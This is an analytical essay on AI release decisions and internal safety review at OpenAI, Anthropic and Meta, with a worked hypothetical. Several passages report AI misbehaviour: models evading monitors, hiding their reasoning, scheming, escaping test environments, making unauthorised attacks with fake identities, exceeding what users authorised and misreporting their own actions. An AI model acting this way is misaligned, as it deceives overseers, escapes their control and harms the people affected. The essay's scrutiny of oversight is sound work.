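Outside testers had limited opportunities to influence the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and could not complete tests of how well Astra would evade monitors during longer tasks. To its credit, OpenAI published these limitations, but it released the model without those results.

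OpenAI has also revised the card since the launch. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the alignment tests, stressing that a model that never misbehaves in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart comparing models, which it said was to reduce confusion. These changes look like improvements, but anyone who uses the current card to reconstruct the 3 September decision could credit the reviewers with more caution than the original text expressed.

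The warning about reliability soon proved relevant. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked computer systems outside its assigned task, while its predecessor did so in 55% of the hardest cases. But on 28 September, Jackson recounts, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The result is hard to interpret because Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute found it concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

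A system card is fairly good evidence of what the reviewers could have known, but much weaker evidence of what they argued about, because it is completed after they have agreed, like an ethicist's entry in a hospital chart.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

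GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

The fault may have been closely connected with the model's main selling point. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at completing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps ...*). A model that carries on when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to do something nobody authorised. Jain described this as a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release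 next Astra model over safety worries*). So the decision was partly about how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for a more capable product, which a test score alone can't settle.

News of the cancelled launch came at a bad time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, since calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. But investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so cancelling would have been a risky way to attract attention.

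OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. A research ethics board would probably call this a request for changes rather than a refusal, because the applicant can correct the problem and resubmit.

OpenAI gave reasons about the model but did not make clear how it reached the decision internally. Jain spoke for the company as its head of safety systems, but that doesn't show that her team had the final say. We don't know whether the SAG recommended cancellation, or whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. If everyone agreed once they saw the results, the case would show little about what happens when a safety group and a product team disagree.

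Jackson thought the decision was probably right but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it had reportedly waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Its rivals also had strong reasons to release their models quickly, whatever OpenAI did. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

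The company that built a model must be free to withhold it, but this does not answer the objection. Under a rule like the one for American research ethics boards, OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 by itself, but it would have needed an outside body's agreement to release GPT-6. The outside body's competence would then matter more, because a slow or badly informed one could keep useful models from the public. Jackson's argument is strongest against letting the company alone approve a release.

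### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it also applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its main concern was that the model might help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for these protections. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, without delaying the launch.

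Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) made such decisions. They reasoned much as OpenAI did about Astra a year later. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is harmless, which is sensible when tests are uncertain and the possible harm is very large.

The precaution also caused fairly little disruption. The new filters targeted a narrow range of weapons-related requests, so most customers would seldom notice them, and the launch went ahead on the day Anthropic announced them. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic would accept extra work and expense because of an unproven danger, but it doesn't show whether the company would give up a launch.

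Anthropic had also relaxed its security standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May it amended its policy so that the required security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, and the company recorded the amendment in its change log. But its 22 May announcement that it had adopted the stricter level of protection left out this change.

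The Opus 4 system card contains a clear objection from a named reviewer, which is rare in these documents. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version and found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that version either inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice and said it believed later training had largely fixed the underlying problem. Readers can't tell from the card whether Apollo would have been satisfied with the final version. Anthropic's own employees may also have objected, but the clearest objection on record came from outside the company.

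### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's cyber abilities too dangerous. It offered the model to approved organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a sceptical blog post, describes how Anthropic expanded access to a model. Anthropic began with about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing. It then added about 40 organisations, and by June there were 150 in more than 15 countries. Meanwhile, a group on the chat service Discord had reached the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

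A restricted release avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but the company must then decide who benefits. Anthropic had to choose whose software would be protected first, much as the Seattle dialysis committee had to choose which patients would get treatment. Its choice of partners was easy to defend, since a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software can affect an enormous number of people. But two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were also major investors in Anthropic. To judge whether those investments affected the choice, an outsider would need to know how the company chose and which applicants it turned down.

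The people left out had the best reason to object, but they had no part in the decision. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, later made the general case for them. After the July breach, which his company had used open models to investigate, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". But attackers would have broad access too, and a company can't easily tell them from defenders.

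Anthropic exercised restraint by giving up sales to the general public for a time. The incident on Discord shows that a restriction also has to work in practice. A reviewer who approves a limited release relies on every partner and contractor to keep the model secure, much as a research ethics board relies on a researcher to keep the promises in an application.

### Why published accounts favour restraint

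A company has good reasons to disclose a decision to delay a release, because the delay makes it look responsible and may lead customers to conclude that the model is powerful. In 2019, OpenAI declined to release an early GPT model because it considered the model too dangerous, and people, including Kobie, still bring up that decision. A company has much less reason to disclose that its chief executive overruled safety reviewers who wanted a delay.

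Suppose a release board reviews 20 models in a year. It approves 16 without argument. In two cases it asks for a delay and gets one, and in two others leadership rejects its advice. The company publishes 18 ordinary system cards and two posts about the delays. Even if every published statement were accurate, a reader would find only two disputes, both won by the board, when there were actually four and the board lost two.

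How each decision became public is therefore a useful thing to know.

| Decision | Objection or warning on record | Who decided, as far as is known | How the public first heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To release the GPT-4o update | Unease among some expert testers | OpenAI, no one named | Users noticed the flattery |
| To release Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards | Apollo Research's advice about an early version | The chief executive and the RSO, under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic announced it |
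| To limit access to Claude Mythos Preview | None known | Anthropic, no one named | Anthropic announced it |
| To continue the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach | Internal observations in May and an alert in June | On-call staff on 27 June; unnamed people in July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion |
| To slow and then release GPT-6 Astra | Outside experts' argument about an earlier model | OpenAI's leadership, with a recommendation from the SAG | OpenAI told Axios |
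| To cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | OpenAI, no one named | The Wall Street Journal reported it |

The companies announced three of the six decisions themselves, and all three involved some restraint. The two clear mistakes, the GPT-4o update and the tests before the breach, became public because people outside the company noticed the results. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 does not fit neatly with the others, because OpenAI confirmed it only after a newspaper had learned of it.

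Two accounts OpenAI gave a day apart show this contrast. On 20 July it described how it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Both were containment failures, but OpenAI could report that it had stepped in during the first, whereas another company had already detected the second intrusion.

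Companies also choose where their accounts begin and what they include. OpenAI's posts of 7 and 18 August describe new safeguards in detail but don't mention the reported break-up of its Preparedness team the month before, which the company disputes. Staff warnings that leaders ignored also usually reach the public through leaks.

These accounts still have some value as evidence. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that a team had seen warning signs in late May, or that Astra had become harder to monitor, and such admissions deserve more trust than general statements about taking safety seriously. Customers and journalists can also partly check the delays by seeing whether a promised product arrives. The evidence is weakest about the people involved in the decisions. Of the six accounts, only the one about GPT-4o describes a company releasing a version despite doubts about it among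 its own testers, and OpenAI wrote it after users had already seen the result.

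## Leaks, testimony and internal messages from AI companies

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he was back within days. Some of the directors later spoke publicly about the dispute, and former executives testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Other information about internal review has come from leaked documents and from employees who talked to journalists.

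These sources vary in strength. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but mostly answers the questions lawyers choose to ask. An internal document can show what a company decided and who approved it, but not whether staff followed the decision. Named people who speak publicly risk their reputations, but may have a grievance. Readers of an anonymous account have to trust the journalist's judgement of what the source knew.

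The cases also differ in what happened to the review. A company can skip a review that its rules require, narrow it so that reviewers see less, or overrule the reviewers after they object. Sometimes there is no review because no rule requires one.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in products such as the search engine Bing. In 2021 the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says that certain capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

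In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 through Bing on people in India who did not know they were using an unreleased model. OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the companies' joint safety board. This account comes from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, as summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

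According to this account, Microsoft skipped the review. People in the test were using the model, though Microsoft may have thought of a small test as preparation for a release rather than a release. OpenAI's advice had little force because Microsoft already had the model and could run the test itself.

The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. This is much stronger evidence than a single anonymous tip, but weaker than sworn testimony from someone who took part in the decision. Windows Central also reported, in an article about the test and Altman's dismissal, that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

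OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman.

### What the directors were told

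In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey's account relies on insiders, so it is weaker evidence than testimony, although it names Toner, who could have contradicted it.

The joint board reviewed these features, and nobody has reported that Altman overruled it. But he gave the wrong result to the directors, who were supposed to oversee him. He may have misunderstood the joint board's decision, but directors who believed it had approved all three features had no reason to ask about the two it had not approved.

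Toner has also said that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, so its managers may not have thought the launch needed the directors' attention. Toner added that the directors took so long to act because Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation when they raised a concern.

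Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the dispute, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal and concluded that the directors did not fire him over concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion is about why they fired him, and it doesn't contradict what Toner said about ChatGPT.

### Murati's testimony about the safety board

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence from the trial about internal review, because she took part in the events she described.

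After Altman told Murati that the legal department did not think a new GPT model needed safety board review, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to Techyes. She then sent the model to the board anyway, AI Directory reports. So the review was nearly skipped, and it went ahead because a senior executive checked what the chief executive had told her. A more junior employee might have found that harder to do.

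Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in a deposition that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly cited the legal department. Sarkariforms also quotes her as saying he had fostered a "culture of lying and culture of deceit". McCauley and Murati were probably describing the same episode. If so, McCauley's evidence adds less than it appears to, because she may have heard about the conversation secondhand.

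Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a stronger claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to Schizer, an expert witness on how nonprofits are run, who said a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was only giving his opinion on the assumption that Molo's claim was true. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts that claim.

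Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her, which is different from saying the model was dangerous. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". TechCrunch reported that Sutskever, Murati and other employees had also complained that Altman avoided conflict as a manager.

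If Murati is right, this was an unusually clear case of conflict avoidance. A chief executive who wants to skip a review would normally have to explain why, and the safety staff could argue back. Saying the lawyers have already settled the matter avoids that argument. But Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered the legal advice.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported in May that Musk had lost. We can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors believed Murati, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Even if she is right, Murati's account of the safety board could still be true.

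### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and argue that one race was less intelligent than another.

Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples involving children were mistakes that conflicted with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

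The document is strong evidence because Reuters had it and Meta accepted that it was real. Unlike in the OpenAI cases, nobody skipped the review or overruled the reviewers, who apparently approved the rules.

Meta's explanation leaves unclear how carefully the reviewers read the document they approved. They may have seen the passages and thought them acceptable, or they may have signed a long document without examining every example. Somebody could also have added the passages after the approval. The list of approvers doesn't show which happened, or whether the chief ethicist objected to anything before signing.

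Routinization plausibly explains part of this. Staff who write detailed rules for chatbots have to distinguish finely between many similar sentences. They can become so absorbed in where to draw the line that they stop asking whether the chatbot should be having that kind of conversation at all. An outsider who sees only the finished rule may notice the problem immediately.

### Automated risk reviews at Meta

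Three months before the Reuters report, NPR obtained internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments covered the risks of changes to products such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including risks to privacy and young people. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before it reached users.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. This narrows the scope of human review, because reviewers would see far fewer changes.

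Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both can be true if Meta meant only the simplest cases in those areas, but a person or a program still has to decide which cases are simple.

There are good reasons to automate some reviews. A large company makes many small changes, and reviewers who have to check the colour of every button will have less time for a feature that lets strangers contact children. Software also applies the same rule to every team, however powerful, whereas human reviewers may need to stay on good terms with the teams they review.

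The main weakness is that the product team fills in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers don't mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger had seen some self-assessments become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. If the team doesn't recognise a risk, an automated system may approve the change, whereas a human reviewer can ask about something the form left out.

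However, several departments had signed off on the chatbot rules, which is a reason not to idealise the human reviewers. Replacing them with software doesn't necessarily mean losing careful review.

### Staff warnings about security at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents charged one of its engineers with planting it. Several former employees were not surprised. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes warnings that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and that employees took to senior leaders and the board of directors.

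The main worry was that too many people could see too much technical information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search through it.

Reuters relied mainly on five anonymous people. After talking with leaders, some staff were convinced that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar argument under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

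OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and the shared store doesn't contain the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach. One said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

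The employees' warnings reached the people in charge, but Reuters does not describe any point at which a safety body had to approve the security arrangements before work continued. Reviewers were apparently never asked, and leaders could listen to each warning without having to make a formal decision. Security also matters for release decisions, because someone who steals a model can remove the safeguards that reviewers relied on when they approved it.

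### Three dismissals and the monitoring of Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported concerns that Astra was hard to monitor. OpenAI's system card confirmed two days later that it was, so the public would soon have learned this without the article. The article also reported that the problem had caused concern before the launch.

About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

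In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models closely and to keep its commitment to place outside auditors inside the company. They also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

OpenAI said the employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy, and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. But Korbak said the company told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

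All three are named witnesses with direct knowledge of what happened to them, but they have an interest in defending themselves. OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps for legal reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals can still affect later reviews, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safer not to talk to an auditor.

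### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It therefore did much of the work on which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) bases its recommendations. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work between existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity.

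TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody seems to have lost their job in the split. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI had already broken up its groups working on aligning very powerful AI and on readiness for artificial general intelligence.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports Brockman's argument that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. It contrasts this with an anonymous source's remark to the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

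On 18 August OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but disagree about whether they still form a team.

There are reasonable arguments for both arrangements. A central team can see how risks combine, for example when a model's hacking ability makes it easier to steal biological data. But other staff may send warnings to that team and then forget about them. Safety experts who work alongside engineers can notice problems earlier, but may find it harder to criticise people they work with every day. The reporting line to Jain helps, because a product manager doesn't control the experts' careers if someone in safety does.

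The SAG still made a recommendation on Astra in September, so the reorganisation did not end the review, though it may have narrowed it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's earlier alignment team before resigning in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". He has relevant experience, but he left before this reorganisation and later joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

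### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

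The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

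Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report but few relative to the two companies' thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. The article is good evidence that a serious dispute existed, but weaker evidence of how many people were on each side, because employees who were comfortable with the plans had less reason to call a reporter.

An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also noted that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a strong objection to keeping models in-house, especially since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

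Six days later, Anthropic announced a pause. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that its chief executive, Amodei, said the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The announcement makes the Axios report more credible, because the company's leadership evidently shared some of the employees' concerns. It doesn't show that the employees caused the pause, because Amodei had been writing about the pace of development since September.

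The Axios report describes employees arguing about models that their companies had not yet decided to release. It does not describe anyone skipping or overruling a release board. If a company keeps such a model for its own use, its release board may never have to decide on it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Best source | What happened to the review | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Reporting from interviews and documents | Skipped | OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations |
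| Three GPT-4 features | Insider accounts in a book | Carried out, but the directors heard the wrong result | No specific reply known |
| Launch of ChatGPT | Named witness | Directors never asked | The board's chair cited an outside investigation of Altman's dismissal |
| New GPT model, probably GPT-4 Turbo | Sworn testimony | Nearly skipped | OpenAI contested the lawsuit, which the jury rejected |
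| Meta's chatbot rules | Document that Meta confirmed | Carried out, and the reviewers approved | The passages about children were mistakes |
| Meta's automated reviews | Internal documents | Narrowed | Only low-risk decisions would be automated |
| Security at OpenAI | Anonymous sources and one named former employee | Never asked | OpenAI invests heavily in security |
| Preparedness team | Anonymous sources, with some facts confirmed | Possibly narrowed | OpenAI has not disbanded the team |
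| Unreleased models | More than two dozen anonymous sources | No release decision yet | Both companies may slow releases |

None of these accounts describes a chief executive who read a release board's formal objection and overruled it, although OpenAI's framework explicitly allows this. The closest case is the test in India, where Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice. Executives may seldom need to overrule a board if they can avoid asking it, or if its members don't press their objections. Such decisions may also have happened without anyone talking about them.

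### Why leaks show mostly failures

An employee who thinks a review went well has little reason to risk their job by describing it to a reporter, and the reporter would probably not publish the story. Evidence from lawsuits is similarly selective, because lawyers look for what will most embarrass the other side.

Failures can be much more common among leaked reviews than among all reviews. Suppose that 10 of 100 reviews go badly, and that the public learns of 30% of the bad reviews and 1% of the good ones. It would then know of three bad reviews and roughly one good one. About three-quarters of the leaked cases would be failures, compared with a tenth of all reviews.

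Several reports can come from the same few people. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were all involved in the dispute over Altman's dismissal, and their accounts have appeared in news articles, a book and a trial. A reader who counts each new article separately will overestimate how much independent evidence there is.

Leaks are still valuable because they can show what happened before the official record began. If Murati sent the model to the safety board, OpenAI's files would show a completed review, just as they would for a model that nobody had tried to exempt. Only her testimony shows that the review almost didn't happen. Similarly, published chatbot rules would not normally name the departments that approved them.

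Most of these cases concern OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that its rivals review their models more carefully. OpenAI had an unusually public fight over its chief executive, and Musk's lawyers later questioned several of the people involved under oath.

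## What the evidence predicts for a contested release decision

The public mostly hears about a release decision when a company has held back or something has gone wrong, so the known cases can't show how a release board usually handles a contested decision. But people in hospitals, research ethics boards and technology companies share some habits that suggest what a release board will do. An auditor or a well-placed employee could check these predictions.

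Suppose a company that uses OpenAI's written procedure wants to launch Heron, a faster version of a model it already sells, in three weeks. A biologist on the safety staff thinks Heron is unusually good at helping beginners work out why an experiment failed, which could also help someone trying to make a weapon. Two other testers noticed that long conversations with Heron had changed their minds about politics. The head of product wants to launch before a rival does.

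### Hard questions will fall outside the review

First, someone has to decide whether the procedure applies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a release that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. The head of product argues that the older model's report covers Heron. Because it is unclear whether it does, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. It will probably agree to look at the biology and leave the political effects to another team.

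Under OpenAI's framework, nobody would have to decide before the launch whether Heron is too persuasive. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow shift in users' opinions would probably fail at least one of these tests, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit them. In its legal compliance document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

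Boards have good reasons to keep their scope narrow. An influence campaign may use many accounts, so monitoring can catch what a laboratory test would miss, and a board that reviewed every kind of harm would do few reviews well. But a narrow scope also lets reviewers avoid arguments, because they can call a question someone else's job without telling a colleague that he is wrong. We should therefore expect boards to exclude disputed questions more often than equally serious undisputed ones.

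Eli Lilly's bioethics committee never reviewed marketing, where one of its ethicists saw most of the conflicts. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or other use of models with tools. These cases show that serious problems can arise outside a review's scope, but not that anyone limited the scope to avoid a dispute. Murati's testimony that a chief executive said a model needed no review comes closer to showing that. A list of the SAG's decisions on scope could refute the prediction if it showed that the group took on unclear cases just as readily when a product team objected.

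### Arguments about values will become arguments about tests

Staff next run automated tests, each with a cutoff score chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Heron scores 61% on a biology test with a cutoff of 65%. The biologist objects that the test consists of single questions, while Heron is strongest at helping a user over many attempts. The head of product replies that the company chose the cutoff before anyone knew Heron's score.

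Their underlying disagreement is about how much extra risk of a biological attack the company should accept to give millions of people a good laboratory tutor. The SAG will probably discuss whether the test was good enough instead, because its members know how to answer that question and nobody is embarrassed if new data settle it. The framework gives them little help in deciding how much risk to accept. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient.

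The SAG could order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a study in which beginners attempt laboratory work with and without Heron. This would be worth doing because better facts settle many disputes. But if the study showed that Heron raises the beginners' success rate from 10% to 14%, the SAG would still have to decide whether that increase is acceptable.

The evidence for this prediction is fairly strong. The doctors in Anspach's intensive care units argued from brain scans, the consultations that Hauschildt and De Vries studied most often fell back on a clinical judgement, and OpenAI trusted good metrics over testers' unease when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. The prediction would be in doubt if SAG accepted the test results but still recommended against a release because the benefits did not justify the remaining risk. Even two or three such recommendations would matter,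 because the procedure does so little to encourage them.

### Members will settle objections before the meeting

The biologist tells her manager, who mentions her worry to the SAG's chair. The chair asks the head of product to accept a filter on questions about failed experiments, and he agrees to a narrower one that covers only dangerous organisms. When the SAG meets, that filter is already in the proposal, nobody objects, and the minutes show a unanimous recommendation.

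The biologist may be satisfied, or she may have concluded that this was the most she could get. Private negotiation often produces a better plan than a meeting, because people can change their minds without an audience. But she also has reasons to keep her objection private. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's members for a year at a time, and three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

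Research ethics boards partly contradict this prediction. The boards that Stark observed voted almost unanimously, but after their members had argued during the meeting. Hospital charts fit the prediction better, because the consultant often writes the report after helping to build a consensus.

A lack of dissent in the minutes doesn't support this prediction, because genuine agreement would leave the same record. A fair test would compare the minutes with each member's private opinion, written down before anyone discussed the release. The prediction is wrong if those opinions already agree, or if the minutes report the disagreements.

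Outsiders may soon be able to collect some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 the company began bringing in four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes. The assessors' job is to study models and safeguards rather than the SAG, but an employee could tell them about an objection that never reached the SAG.

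### Boards will add conditions more often than they refuse

The SAG recommends releasing Heron with the filter and a month of extra monitoring. A conditional release gives the biologist a concession and lets the launch go ahead, so everyone can accept it. The framework also makes this outcome more likely, because it doesn't let the SAG simply recommend against a release. But research ethics boards, which can refuse, also tend to approve with conditions.

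The conditions placed on a release can be demanding enough to inconvenience a company's customers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

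How much the conditions burden the company is therefore more informative than how many there are. Heron's filter would affect few customers and would not delay the launch. A stronger version of the prediction is that boards will rarely impose a condition that delays a launch or removes a main selling point. Astra is some evidence against this version because OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, but it is unclear whether the SAG asked for the delay. The weaker version would be wrong if, over a series of contested releases, boards refused outright as often as they approved with conditions.

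### More releases will bring more templates

Heron sells well, and six weeks later the company wants to release a smaller version, a voice version and an agent. The SAG already has a set of tests, a list of safeguards and a finished report, so staff copy the report and change the details. That is probably sensible for the smaller version. But the agent can act for hours while its user is asleep, and the old report has no section on unsupervised use.

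OpenAI expects something like this. In its framework, it says that it now releases models more often and so needs tests it can run quickly on each one, and it predicts that most releases will need few new safeguards. In September 2026, Gangwar described OpenAI's pace as "breakneck". OpenAI released Astra early that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about three weeks later. It covered Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's system card, and a week later it added another appendix for Dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra.

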